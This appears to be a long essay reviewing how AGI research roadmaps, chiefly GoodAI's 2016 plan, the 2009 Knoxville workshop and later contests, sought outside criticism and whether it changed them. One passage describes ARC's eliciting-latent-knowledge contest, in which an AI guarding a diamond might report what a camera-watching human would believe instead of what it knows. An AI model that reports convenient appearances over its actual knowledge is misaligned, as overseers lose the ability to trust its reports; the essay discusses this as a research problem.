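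Comment periods are also biased towards friendly responses. The two leaders of the American roadmap and all six workshop chairs worked at universities, and their report recommended ten years of federal funding for university research centres. Many of the people most likely to comment stood to benefit from that funding. Taxpayers who thought the money would do more good elsewhere could comment too, but only if they heard about the draft.

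GoodAI could easily have combined the two methods. It might have sent the roadmap first to a few researchers who rejected its premises, published their reviews alongside the draft, and then accepted public comments until the end of January 2017. GoodAI's contest on gradual learning opened in February, so a convincing objection to the company's definition of a skill would have arrived just before hundreds of people began building systems around that definition.

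## Getting other groups to work on a shared roadmap

Joining a shared roadmap takes more commitment than criticising a laboratory's plan, because researchers have to fit their own plans into one that others also want to follow, and may have to give up parts of them. AGI researchers tried to draw up such a roadmap in 2009. GoodAI founded an institute in 2016 to compare existing roadmaps, and later offered prizes and grants for work on its own open problems.

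### The 2009 workshop

In October 2009, Itamar Arel and Ben Goertzel, who had helped popularise the term AGI, brought together a small group of AGI researchers for a weekend at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. Goertzel later wrote that they had wanted to measure progress "along an agreed upon path" to human-level AGI (reported in Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019, *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*).

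Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, written by a participant a few days after the Knoxville meeting, compares the meeting with a recent roadmap for nanotechnology. People from universities, industry and national laboratories had put their names to the nanotechnology roadmap, which helped to show that the field's boldest goal was feasible. The researchers in Knoxville already believed in their goal, and wanted to take stock of the field and find milestones for judging progress. The people who wrote the chip industry's roadmap knew what a chip was, but the main problem for the Knoxville researchers, the participant wrote, was that "we don't really know how intelligence works". Nobody could say which parts of intelligence were essential, or whether it came from a few powerful principles or a huge collection of tricks.

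The group first looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded program could not. The best-known candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. But it might be too hard to serve as a milestone, and it rewards a machine for fooling a judge, so the participants proposed their own tests. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes seven of these as "scenarios", each combining an environment with tasks to perform in it. The right-hand column of the table follows Gruetzemacher and Paradice's reading of the original diagram.

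| Scenario | What the AI has to do | Level of human development |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including ones its developers have never seen, from the picture, sound and score | All levels |
| Preschool | Build with blocks, talk, play ball and act, as a robot or a simulated character | Lower middle |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story as a film sequence, or describe a film in words | Lower middle to high |
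| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass the children's tests | Middle to high |
| School | Keep up with a real high-school class | Middle to high, with more use of tools |
| Coffee | Enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee | High, but short of full human intelligence |
| Employment | Learn to do most of the work that people do for pay | Highest |

The coffee test came from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever pass it. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder must have no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots.

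The participant who proposed this test argued that cheating would be uneconomical. Engineers could hand-code most of the necessary skills, but if they only wanted coffee, it would be much cheaper to build a coffee machine into the robot. A team that wanted to pass would do better to build a robot that could learn household chores in general. This argument depends on the cost of hand-coding and how badly a team wants to win, so it gives some reason to expect honest entries but doesn't guarantee them.

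Some scenarios let researchers skip problems they weren't working on. In the school scenario, the AI joins the class through a large screen and receives descriptions of what people say and do, so it needs no vision or speech recognition. If software can't produce those descriptions well enough, hidden human assistants can provide them. Adams and colleagues allowed this so that groups could work on different parts of AGI at the same time, and a group studying reasoning wouldn't have to wait for another group to build reliable vision.

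### Why the participants could not agree on one route

The only 13 participants were all chosen because human-level AI was their main research subject. They agreed on little, and each tended to favour a roadmap that suited their existing work. Some of this may have been self-interest, because an early milestone on a shared roadmap brings attention to whoever is closest to reaching it. But researchers usually choose an approach because they think it is the best one, so honest judgement would have produced the same pattern. A larger group would not have helped much, because there are nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers in the field, according to Adams and colleagues.

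The clearest disagreement was over the order of the skills. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often assume that a system should learn to see and move before it learns language and reasoning, while those who build on logic tend to start with language and reasoning and add seeing and moving later.

One way to combine two such plans is to keep only what both groups accept. Suppose the first group's order is seeing, moving, talking, reasoning, while the second group's is talking, reasoning, seeing, moving. Of the six possible pairs of skills, the groups agree on the order of only two, with seeing before moving and talking before reasoning. If a third group wants a robot to move before it can see, only one pair is left. With 13 participants, there may be no pair that everyone puts in the same order.

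Adams and colleagues gave up on ordering the skills because they argued that any order would favour some approaches and damage the cooperation the field needed. They also had no agreed starting point, since different approaches assume different initial states. They compared their task to drawing a road map of a country, in which the land and the towns come first and a driver can choose among several roads. Their landscape has two axes. One follows Piaget's stages of individual child development, which GoodAI also used. The other is based on the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people and from the tools of their culture. They placed the seven scenarios on this landscape without drawing routes between them.

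A map organised by child development is less neutral than it looks. A group that starts with logic may have a system that can solve textbook problems but cannot pick up a block. That group appears on the map to have skipped the early stages, although its members would say they started somewhere else.

Leaving out the order also made the map less useful. A laboratory can't use it to decide what to work on next, and experiments can't disprove it as easily as they could GoodAI's partial order of skills.

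### Judging a half-finished AGI

The participants also needed a way to measure progress that was fair to everybody. Adams and colleagues list 14 areas of human competence, including memory, planning, emotion and social interaction, and give sample tasks for some of them. In one task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the AI has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

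They suggest a rough scale for progress. If a system does well in several scenarios on tasks covering a quarter of the 14 areas (4 after rounding up), its creators can reasonably claim interesting progress. At half (7), they can claim very substantial progress, and at 90% (13), they are close to the goal.

Goertzel was one of the paper's 12 authors, but he had recently given a reason to doubt any scale of this kind. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) sketches an explanation based on "tricky cognitive synergy". Cognitive synergy is the idea that the parts of a general intelligence help one another and so achieve far more together than separately.

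A hypothetical example shows how this could distort the measurements. Suppose a system has five parts, each working at some level between 0 and 1, and its overall ability is the product of the five numbers. When every part works at 0.8, the system's ability is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33% of its finished level. Raising every part to 0.9 increases this to 59%. If four parts are perfect and the fifth works at 0.1, the system reaches only 10%, and a simple specialised program will probably beat it on any test.

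Under these assumptions, a group close to success could look worse than one getting nowhere. Researchers who believe this have good reason to reject other people's intermediate milestones, but researchers whose projects are failing can use the same argument as an excuse. Goertzel still held this view in his 2014 survey *Artificial General Intelligence*. He concluded that testing for finished human-level AGI might be fairly simple, for instance by seeing whether a robot can graduate from university, but that measures of partial progress remained controversial.

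A team could also complete a list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each one and adding a switch to choose among them. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach. They hoped to discourage it by setting a few dozen related tasks and drawing the environment from a broad class, so that the AI would face an arbitrary preschool rather than one its developers had studied.

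### What became of the 2009 map

At the end of the 2012 paper, Adams and colleagues asked other AGI researchers to help describe the scenarios in more detail, refine the list of competences and attach tasks and measurements to them. They also welcomed new scenarios and mentioned art, social life and complicated rescues as gaps.

A fuller version apparently never appeared. In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice were still calling the workshop the only systematic mapping of the subject. Other researchers did read the paper by Adams and colleagues, and a University at Buffalo page lists 150 citations for it in Scopus, a database of academic literature. But citing a roadmap takes much less effort than helping to write one, and people went on producing their own. In *From here to AGI*, for example, Goertzel and Gino Yu presented a "practical roadmap" that involved building early applications in several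 areas at once, starting with video games.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice judged the map a much better guide to progress than experts' forecasts. They thought that some of AI's most impressive advances by 2019 had come in video games, reading and school-level tasks, areas that made up more than half of the map, but they admitted that the amount of true progress was debatable. For example, they cite DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays only *StarCraft II*, while the scenario asked for a system that could learn games its developers had never seen. Ten years after the workshop, researchers could still disagree about whether anyone had reached a milestone, although the main purpose of a milestone is to make that clear.

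### GoodAI's institute for comparing roadmaps

In their 2016 position paper, Rosa and Feyereisl of GoodAI proposed an AI Roadmap Institute that would compare rival groups' roadmaps without asking the groups to agree on a route. The institute would translate the roadmaps into common terms that did not depend on any one design, then publish a summary of where they agreed, where they differed and which steps still needed research. Anyone could contribute, and the institute would constantly update the summary and keep it clear to people with little technical knowledge.

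This was a sensible response to what had gone wrong in 2009. Groups that couldn't agree on an order could each keep their own, and a reader could see where they differed. The work also needed only a few people willing to read a lot of roadmaps, and GoodAI could pay them.

Rosa and Feyereisl included a sample of the analysis the institute would carry out "on a daily basis". It compares GoodAI's School for AI with CommAI-env, a learning environment associated with Tomas Mikolov's roadmap. Both environments teach through increasingly complex tasks, starting with ones that are often very simple for humans. The main difference is that an agent sees a world in School for AI but only exchanges messages in CommAI-env.

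According to Rosa and Feyereisl, School for AI gives more direct support than CommAI-env for connecting words with things an agent can see. They conceded that nobody had settled how much of this an agent needs to understand language, and called the two environments complementary. To their knowledge, nobody had yet discussed how to generate tasks in CommAI-env, measure their difficulty and order them, and they suspected that a language-based environment would make this harder.

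The comparison is useful and raises a good open question. Large language models have since learned a great deal from text alone, which suggests that an agent needs less contact with a visible world than GoodAI's choice of environment implied. But the sample is a few paragraphs of ordinary prose, and Rosa and Feyereisl don't translate either environment into common terms. Their own company also built one of the two environments, so a comparison by someone who had built neither would have been more convincing.

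Even a single item is difficult to translate. In School for AI, an agent might have to notice that an object in a room has changed. In a text environment, the teacher could send the strings "aaaa" and "aaba" and ask whether they differ. If the institute filed both tasks under "detecting a change", the two roadmaps would appear to agree, even though an agent that passes the text version might be unable to detect a change in a picture. If the institute used a narrower term, such as "detecting a change in an image", the text environment would have no matching item. Whoever chooses how broad the terms are therefore largely decides how much agreement the comparison finds.

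GoodAI founded the institute on 8 December 2016 at the NIPS conference in Barcelona. GoodAI's *Events* page lists four more events, all within the next six months. The company met brain-imaging researchers in Tokyo in March to discuss theories of consciousness and the path to general AI. It held a workshop in Prague in April to introduce the institute's first results, followed by a talk in Berlin in May and another Prague workshop, on avoiding an AI race, on 28 May.

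GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* describes the institute's subject as two kinds of roadmap, one for reaching general AI and one for keeping humanity safe. The institute's publications leaned towards safety. Two of the three titles in GoodAI's *Proposals* concern the AI race, and the third is *Back to the core of intelligence … to really move to the future*. These publications fall far short of an updated map of the whole field or a daily comparison. The race may have been an easier subject to share, because people who disagree about how an AI should learn can still discuss what happens if laboratories neglect safety to gain time.

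### Whether anyone had drawn a real map

Gruetzemacher and Paradice reviewed these efforts in 2019 and concluded that none had produced a map. They noted that the institute's own roadmap was a flow chart of possible futures, less technical than the others and mostly about the AI race, but they thought it might come closest to what they had in mind.

They used "map" to mean the lattice of connected paths that they were proposing to draw themselves. That definition excludes almost all earlier work, but their criticism still holds under a looser definition. The 2009 group had placed seven scenarios on a chart without connecting them, and Mikolov and his colleagues had described a whole training process but proposed nothing concrete for its hardest steps.

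Gruetzemacher and Paradice's method deals with disagreement by letting experts split into groups that each explore a different vision of how AGI might arrive. The participants later vote with stickers on which elements to keep, and a facilitator joins the pieces on a wall with coloured ribbon. A route that only two of 15 experts believe in might well disappear in the vote, but participants can put more than one sticker on the same item, so two determined people can keep an unpopular idea on the wall. When they published the proposal, Gruetzemacher and Paradice had tried the method once, with early-career researchers.

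Gruetzemacher and Paradice had a higher opinion of a 2017 paper that was not a roadmap, praising its technical detail and how well it had stood up to open commentary from other researchers. In it, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues listed the ingredients they thought a human-like machine would need, including an intuitive grasp of physics and the ability to learn how to learn. Its passage on future directions also highlighted attention, a method that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input and that soon led to startling progress in language models. It may be easier for four people who already share an outlook to write something specific than for 13 people who don't.

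Later writers stopped seeking agreement on a roadmap and asked what an outsider could learn by watching. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) is about how to tell when AGI is close enough for a government to invest heavily in it, as the United States did in the atomic bomb. The answer depends on the problem's "surface area", roughly how much of it large numbers of people could usefully work on at once. The paper offers six signs that this area is growing, which it describes as rough. A 2026 study, Fletcher and Vu Khan's *Pathways to AGI*, has separate sections on the paths of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Describing each path separately doesn't require the companies to cooperate with the people making the roadmap or with each other.

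### The gradual-learning contest

Prize money gives other groups a reason to work on a roadmap they didn't write. In 2016, Rosa and Feyereisl suggested a two-stage competition. Participants would first work out what gradual learning required and how to test for it. They would then build an agent that met those requirements, and the winner of this second stage would receive millions of dollars.

GoodAI asked entrants for agents straight away in the first round of the General AI Challenge, in 2017. The round ran in an adapted version of CommAI-env, so the agents exchanged text with a teacher program rather than exploring the visual world of GoodAI's own school. GoodAI published practice tasks but hid the ones used in the final evaluation, so entrants could not pass it by writing a separate program for each task and joining them with a big switch statement.

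The contest tested whether anyone could build an agent that reused earlier skills to learn later ones. The rest of GoodAI's roadmap depended on this, because a list of thousands of skills was of little use without such an agent. Only eight of the 13 submissions were agents, and none solved all the hidden tasks. If the four finalists split their $7,000 equally, the one who had worked for more than 150 hours earned less than $12 an hour.

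This failure is only weak evidence that gradual learning was out of reach in 2017. If it was within reach and each of the eight agents had a 10% chance of solving every task, the chance that all eight would fail was 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%. With 30 agents of the same quality, that chance would have been only 4%, and their failure would have given GoodAI good reason to think the problem was harder than it had assumed. Even 10% may be too high, since at least one finalist was working in the evenings and at weekends.

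The result showed that the problem was not easy and a small prize would not persuade many people to spend months on it. GoodAI could not have learned this from comments. Someone who tries to build an agent soon finds out which part is missing, but a reader can write that gradual learning sounds promising without knowing how to make it work.

GoodAI might have learned more from the original first stage. Its roadmap was weakest on tests, and a test is much quicker to write than an agent. Some entrants could have competed to design a set of tasks that an agent can pass only by reusing what it has learned, while others looked for ways to pass without doing so. GoodAI would then have had a better test before it asked anyone to build an agent to pass it.

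### Grants in place of prizes

Contest entrants take the risk, because they do the work first and most are paid nothing. This suits hobbyists and established researchers who have an unused result to submit, but few university groups can have a student spend a year on a project that will probably earn no money. With a grant, the funder takes the risk by paying for the work before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

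The grants in GoodAI's 2021 roadmap were probably the closest the company came to getting several groups to work on one plan, though the recipients had not agreed on a common route. GoodAI had chosen them and arranged their projects in its own scheme, and a recipient could do good work without believing in the whole scheme. The company had in effect stopped looking for agreement and was paying for contributions instead. This was more realistic, but it left GoodAI to combine the contributions by itself.

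### A prize for written ideas

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, ran a contest in January and February 2022. Its subject was "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but the picture still looks fine to the diamond's owner. The developers want to train the AI to answer "Is the diamond there?" truthfully, but they can only train it on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, an AI that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe, so the developers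 can't tell from training alone which of the two they have produced.

ARC offered up to $50,000 for a written training strategy, and tried to think of a situation in which each entry would produce the wrong kind of AI. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. ARC published the main ideas in groups, with the objection it thought defeated each one.

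| | GoodAI, 2017 | ARC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What most entrants had to produce | An agent that runs | A written strategy |
| Submissions | 13, including 8 agents | 197 |
| How the organisers tested them | Hidden tasks, and a jury | A search for counterexamples |
| Total awarded | $7,000 | $274,000 |
| Complete solutions | None | None |

ARC's larger prizes must explain some of the difference in numbers, and so must the work involved, since a thoughtful person can write a proposal in a few days. The entries took more effort than a blog comment but were not full solutions. Each had to answer a precise question, so ARC could say exactly why it failed. An entrant who disagreed could examine the counterexample and look for a way around it.

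ARC also judged the strategies proposed for its own problem. A written strategy fails when the judges find a counterexample that convinces them, whereas an agent passes or fails GoodAI's hidden tasks regardless of who is judging. ARC's researchers might have rewarded a bad idea because they overlooked a flaw, or dismissed a good one because they were too attached to a particular objection. Publishing their reasons gave outsiders a chance to catch either mistake.

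### Where prizes fail

A laboratory can use a prize to learn how many people can make progress on a problem, and how far they get, for a given amount of money. A prize can also show that the problem was badly described, for example if half the entrants solve a different problem from the one the organisers intended. GoodAI could have learned from its 13 submissions how outsiders understood gradual learning, even though none of them won.

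But contests are a poor way to build the cooperation that the 2009 group wanted, because entrants have a reason to keep their best ideas from one another until the deadline. Adams and colleagues also objected that a contest has to choose its tasks, and usually their order, so it appeals mainly to researchers whose approach fits those choices. They doubted that any successful competition could cover a whole roadmap, and preferred to have many groups work on the same scenarios in parallel and compare what they learned, with or without a judge.

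A contest may leave out the people a laboratory most needs to hear from. A researcher who thought gradual learning was the wrong goal could have told GoodAI so in an email, but had little reason to enter its competition. In June 2017, while the entrants were still at work, Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues at Google published an attention-based design that did not address GoodAI's question but was the basis for the language models that Gruetzemacher and Paradice found startling two years later.

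## What happened to the drafts afterwards

After a consultation ends, outsiders can look for its effects in the next version of the draft. GoodAI promised new versions of both its documents, but its plans changed so much over the following decade that connecting them to readers' comments takes some investigation.

### How to tell whether comments changed a draft

The first step is to compare the two versions and list the differences. A change log, which records what the authors changed and why, saves work and can reveal changes that a reader would miss. The next step is to check whether a comment asked for each change before the authors made it.

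The hardest part of measuring the effect of comments is ruling out changes the lab would have made anyway. Suppose a roadmap lists 100 skills and readers comment on 20 of them. In the next version, the lab revises eight of those 20 and 24 of the other 80. It revised 30% of the skills nobody mentioned, so it would probably have revised about six of the 20 without any comments. That leaves about two revisions due to the comments. Even two may be too many, because readers tend to comment on the weakest items, which the lab was most likely to fix.

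The content of a change can help show whether feedback led to it. If a reader had advised GoodAI to split anomaly detection into noticing a change and noticing something unusual, and the next roadmap had made the same split, that would be better evidence of the reader's influence than a tidier definition. But four weeks after the release, GoodAI's lessons already included a task on detecting changes, so the company might have thought of the split while writing them.

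In April 2018, Rosa dismissed an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The essay described an unnamed company in Eastern Europe that had asked outsiders for ideas and "distilled that input" into a plan to put all its requirements into one universal algorithm. Brooks quoted a sentence from a preview post that Rosa published in December 2015, almost 11 months before GoodAI put its roadmap out for review. Rosa explained in that post that the team had worked out the requirements by analysing simple games, so outsiders probably had little to do with the sentence.

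### The editions GoodAI promised

GoodAI promised a version 2.0 of its framework with more illustrations and a version 3.0 with formal proofs, but neither seems to have appeared. Its *Framework* page offered a single document in December 2024, and in September 2025 GoodAI still listed no later edition. In the nine blog posts it published between the release and the end of September 2017, GoodAI did not announce a new edition of the framework or the roadmap. It also did not announce the "workflow" document on designing and testing a curriculum, which it had promised for 2017.

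The illustrations were no great loss, but the order of the roadmap's skills depended partly on the missing mathematics.

It is slightly less clear whether GoodAI revised the roadmap. GoodAI's website dates it to 2017, which could point to a revised version, but the description on the roadmap page repeats almost word for word what Rosa wrote in August 2016, three months before the consultation, including the warning that there "will still be many parts missing". The description therefore can't reflect the consultation's results. GoodAI may have replaced the file in 2017 and kept the old description, but if so, it didn't tell reviewers what had changed.

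The closest follow-up was *Unsolved Problems in AI*, a February 2017 blog post by Simon Andersson, who had also worked on the roadmap. GoodAI introduced it as an overview of the greatest challenges in the whole field, so it at most complemented the roadmap's list of open problems.

### Badger

In December 2019, GoodAI published a very different plan. Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2019), in *BADGER*, describe an agent made up of many small units called experts. All the experts follow the same rule for sending messages and updating their memories, but each has a memory of its own. Training takes place in two loops:

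- In the outer loop, the researchers train the agent in many environments and adjust the shared rule until it helps the agent adapt quickly to new tasks.
- In the inner loop, which is the agent's lifetime, the rule no longer changes. The agent learns only through the messages its experts exchange and the changes in their memories.

The example of the agent that has to notice something odd in a room shows the difference from 2016. Under the old plan, GoodAI's researchers would have written a routine for comparing images, or designed easier lessons leading up to the task. With Badger, they would train the shared rule in thousands of environments and hope the experts could then work out together what a normal room looks like. The researchers would no longer choose most of the built-in skills, because an automated search would find a general way of learning.

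The new paper no longer includes the ordered list of skills. Its roadmap is a diagram with two stages, one for finding the shared rule and one for using it. Gradual learning became one of several abilities that GoodAI hoped would emerge from the right rule.

The first results came from toy tasks. Agents could learn while the shared rule stayed fixed, and could handle more or fewer inputs than they had trained on. Adding experts improved the results on some tasks. But Rosa and colleagues thought the rules they had found were probably too specific to the training tasks to work on other tasks.

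The first item on their list of next steps was evidence of gradual learning. Three years after the consultation, the company had changed its method but still couldn't show the ability that its 2016 plan required an AI to have before its first lesson.

The Badger paper also has a section of self-criticism, which improves on the framework's because it answers some of the objections. One objection is that the two loops could require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Rosa and colleagues reply that using 1,000 times the usual computation once would be worthwhile if it made everyone's later training 5% faster. On those figures, the savings would make up for the extra computation after about 20,000 ordinary training runs. That many runs is plausible if the whole field adopts the rule, but much less so if only GoodAI uses it. Readers can check this argument, which was seldom possible with the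 doubts listed in 2016.

### The 2021 roadmap

GoodAI's roadmap for 2021 and 2022 kept Badger and organised the research around four properties the agent should have: learning to learn, lifelong or gradual learning, open-endedness, and the ability to generalise to unfamiliar problems.

GoodAI kept the lessons of increasing difficulty but gave the teacher less authority. In 2016, it had planned that the AI would explore only a little until it had learned its basic skills from a teacher. It now argued that any fixed set of tasks would eventually run out, or at least have none left at the right level, so the agent would have to invent goals of its own.

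Programming by hand also remained part of the project. In a branch called Manual Badger, researchers gave the experts simple behaviours and watched what the group did. Some experiments resembled evolution, with patterns of behaviour competing to spread from one expert to another.

| | Roadmap of 2016 | Badger, 2019 | Roadmap for 2021/22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers provide | A few general built-in skills | A search for one shared learning rule | The same search, or simple behaviours written by hand |
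| How the agent learns | Ordered lessons from a teacher | Messages between its experts | The same, with gradual lessons and goals it invents |
| Place of gradual learning | The principle behind the whole plan | An ability that should emerge | One of four main aims |
| What GoodAI asks of outsiders | Comments from anyone | Discussion, and applications for jobs | Collaboration, partly through grants |

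The entry about jobs comes from a disclaimer on the paper's first page, where Rosa and colleagues say they are publishing partly "for recruiting purposes". GoodAI had not admitted this in 2016.

### Whether outsiders caused the changes

Neither later document attributes any change to a comment on the 2016 drafts. The acknowledgement in the Badger paper goes to honey badgers, especially one in South Africa named Stoffel. The paper's main reference list includes Rosa's video of Stoffel but not GoodAI's framework. The 2021 roadmap thanks the grant recipients for their comments but doesn't describe the comments or GoodAI's response to them.

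The Badger paper shows one small sign of influence from GoodAI's readers. It ends with a list of questions and answers because, Rosa and colleagues write, many readers had found such lists useful in the past. Readers may therefore have changed how the company explained its plans, though GoodAI had asked for more than that.

Brooks is a more interesting candidate for having influenced GoodAI's later work. He complained that the company had an aspiration but no idea how to achieve it, whereas Alan Turing, who had the same aspiration in 1948, "at least had a few suggestions". Twenty months after that complaint, GoodAI published a specific mechanism. The timing and content are consistent with Brooks's influence, but Rosa had publicly rejected his conclusions. GoodAI also had a long list of skills and no agent that could learn them, so it had good reason to look for a mechanism without his prompting.

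GoodAI's own explanation in 2021 was different. It wanted to find a learning algorithm by automated search because the same approach had worked for vision, where learned features had overtaken hand-designed ones. It cited Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. His argument counts against much of the 2016 plan, but he was writing about the whole field.

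Experiments by outsiders also had a clear influence. In early 2021, GoodAI repeated and then built on work by Keren Gu and colleagues on rules that networks can use to update themselves. LeCun also gave more weight to experiments than to comments, and the revision he promised of his own draft apparently never appeared. The influence on GoodAI that can be traced to other researchers came through published research, which the company could have read without holding a consultation, though the emails it never published may also have mattered.

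### What GoodAI works on now

The 2021/22 roadmap is the newest on GoodAI's roadmap page. GoodAI still describes general AI as its long-term goal, but most of its recent work is more practical. Of the ten blog posts that GoodAI published between March 2025 and August 2026, five are about drones and three are about *AI People*, a game with AI characters that the company closed to players indefinitely in April 2025. The other two are essays on AI and society.

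The drone project, Prometheus, began with four engineers and a four-month deadline. According to *Prometheus* (Rosa, 2025), they built a recharging dock and two prototype drones that could fly indoors without a pilot or GPS. GoodAI then moved the project into a separate effort, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, to turn it into a product.

A large language model directs each drone. The drone's software sends the model a written description of the camera's view and a goal, such as searching the second floor for people. The model returns a command to take off, turn or move to a certain point, and a separate controller on the drone carries it out.

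One reader of Rosa's blog asked how the drone could work without a signal, as Rosa had advertised in the headline, if its language model ran in the cloud. GoodAI replied that it was working on a smaller model that would run on the drone itself. In June 2026, GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype with "no signal required". This criticism was better than any in the 2016 thread, but it would still fail the test for influence. Even if the model had moved on board by then, the reader's question probably wasn't the reason, because Rosa had already described the move as the project's end goal in that blog post.

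GoodAI's second drone prototype was ready for trials with outside partners, such as fire brigades and inspection companies. A fire brigade that tries the drone in a smoky building will give GoodAI a different kind of feedback than a roadmap's readers do. In an April 2026 test, the drone flew through a window, smoke and narrow corridors and back out, while people guided it with a few mouse clicks.

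### How the assumptions of 2016 fared

Prometheus nearly reverses the order in GoodAI's old plan, which put off full communication until stage 3. Its language model can already follow written instructions and reason about them when it first encounters the drone. Rosa's 2015 preview also left natural language, reasoning and creativity to future roadmaps, while the first system learned games such as *Pong*.

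Developers train language models mainly by having them predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, so nobody has to decide whether to teach colours before anomaly detection. The 2016 framework advised against teaching specific facts early on, such as the capital of the Czech Republic. A language model learns such facts at the same time as grammar and arithmetic, from the same sentences.

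GoodAI had expected to need a carefully ordered curriculum to get anywhere near human-level ability, but other laboratories made a lot of progress with language models without one. This didn't quite disprove GoodAI's claim that good lessons make learning more efficient. Language models need far more text than any child hears, and they may also learn simple patterns before complicated ones even if nobody arranges them in that order.

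In June 2021, GoodAI apparently still didn't see text models as a serious rival. In its roadmap, it looked forward to agents that would be useful beyond playing computer games or generating "pretty pictures and sensible prose". Four years later, GoodAI was using a language model to fly a drone.

Other parts of GoodAI's thinking have lasted better. A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt while its internal settings stay fixed, which is close to what GoodAI wanted from Badger's inner loop. But the model usually loses what it learned when the conversation ends, so the problem of accumulating skills remains. GoodAI's *Long-Term Memory* project aims to give language-model agents a memory so they can keep learning from experience. This is recognisably the gradual learning of 2016, applied to a system that can already use language.

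A reviewer could have foreseen part of this in November 2016. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) had proposed teaching a machine basic communication first, as a prerequisite for more complex interaction with people. GoodAI had praised that roadmap, so a reviewer could have asked why GoodAI's own AI should learn to see a simulated world before it could hold a conversation.

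GoodAI had partly addressed the need for language. It had found that explaining tasks to an AI without a common language was slow, and it was already working on early language learning. Mikolov and colleagues didn't fully foresee later developments either. They also planned to teach the machine step by step in a simple environment, so a reviewer who preferred their roadmap would have been right about language but wrong about this teaching method.

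A reviewer could have suggested that GoodAI train one agent on its lessons in order and an identical agent on the same exercises shuffled together. If the second had learned just as well, the company would have had a reason to doubt its curriculum before it spent years on it. Suggesting this test didn't require predicting how much a machine could learn from text that people had written for other purposes. That would have taken unusual foresight, since Vaswani and his colleagues had not yet published the transformer design.

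### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It isn't a research plan, but it shows how a company can make outsiders' influence easier to trace. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey in "Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec".

OpenAI had more than 1,000 people around the world rank several possible answers to sensitive questions, rather than asking them to read and criticise the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI looked for a change to the text that would bring it closer to the participants' preferences. The participants mostly agreed with the existing text, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes prompted by the disagreements.

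OpenAI also explained why it hadn't adopted other proposals. It rejected one to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale political persuasion. It deferred another to allow erotica for adults, which it favoured in principle but wasn't ready to offer. The second case shows why the last step of the test still matters. If OpenAI later allows erotica, that will be poor evidence that the survey caused the change, because the company already wanted to make it.

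The method let participants give their views without knowing anything about AI, but it limited what they could say. OpenAI chose the questions, so someone who thought the Model Spec left out an important subject could not raise it by ranking answers. The method would also be hard to use for a research roadmap, because very few people can judge the order of skills in one, even though most can tell which of two answers they prefer.

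OpenAI left a less detailed record for its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they need. OpenAI issued the framework as a beta in December 2023 and published a second version in April 2025. Among other changes, the company replaced four risk levels with two thresholds and stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks.

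OpenAI gave reasons for its main changes, but it didn't publish the comments on the beta or link them to its edits. Its staff had also used the framework on a series of new models in the 16 months between the two versions, which would have given them many reasons of their own to revise it. Someone who had written to OpenAI in 2024 about the four levels therefore couldn't tell whether the letter had contributed to their removal.

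## How much of a plan to reveal

Readers who want to criticise a research plan usually want more detail, but some people who worry about AI safety would publish less because competitors can read the plan too.

This argument began before GoodAI released its drafts. In August 2016, Krakovna (2016) asked in *Clopen AI* which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. She found that even people working on AI safety disagreed, although she thought many were right to fear leaving the creation of AGI to a powerful few.

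### What can be open

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers different kinds of openness separately, since a laboratory can be open about its goals but secretive about its code, or the reverse. He judges each kind by its effect on two problems: how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. The examples in the middle column below come from GoodAI's plan or would fit into one like it.

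| What the laboratory reveals | Example from an AGI roadmap | What Bostrom expects |
|---|---|---|
| Values, goals and governance | The abilities it wants its AI to have, and who may halt the work | Generally good, since it builds trust and helps projects whose goals many people share |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | How it will check an AI that no longer gets rewards from a teacher | Good, unless it gives away too much else |
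| Capabilities and expected progress | The stage its AI has reached, and when it expects the next | Mixed, since society can prepare but the race may intensify |
| Science and source code | The rule by which its AI learns | Faster progress and wider benefits at first, but a closer race near the end |

Bostrom's main worry is about the last row. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more groups will be close to the front. Suppose the leader finishes an AI and needs another six months to make it safe. It can take that time if its lead is long enough, but otherwise it may lose to a less careful developer. The same is true if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

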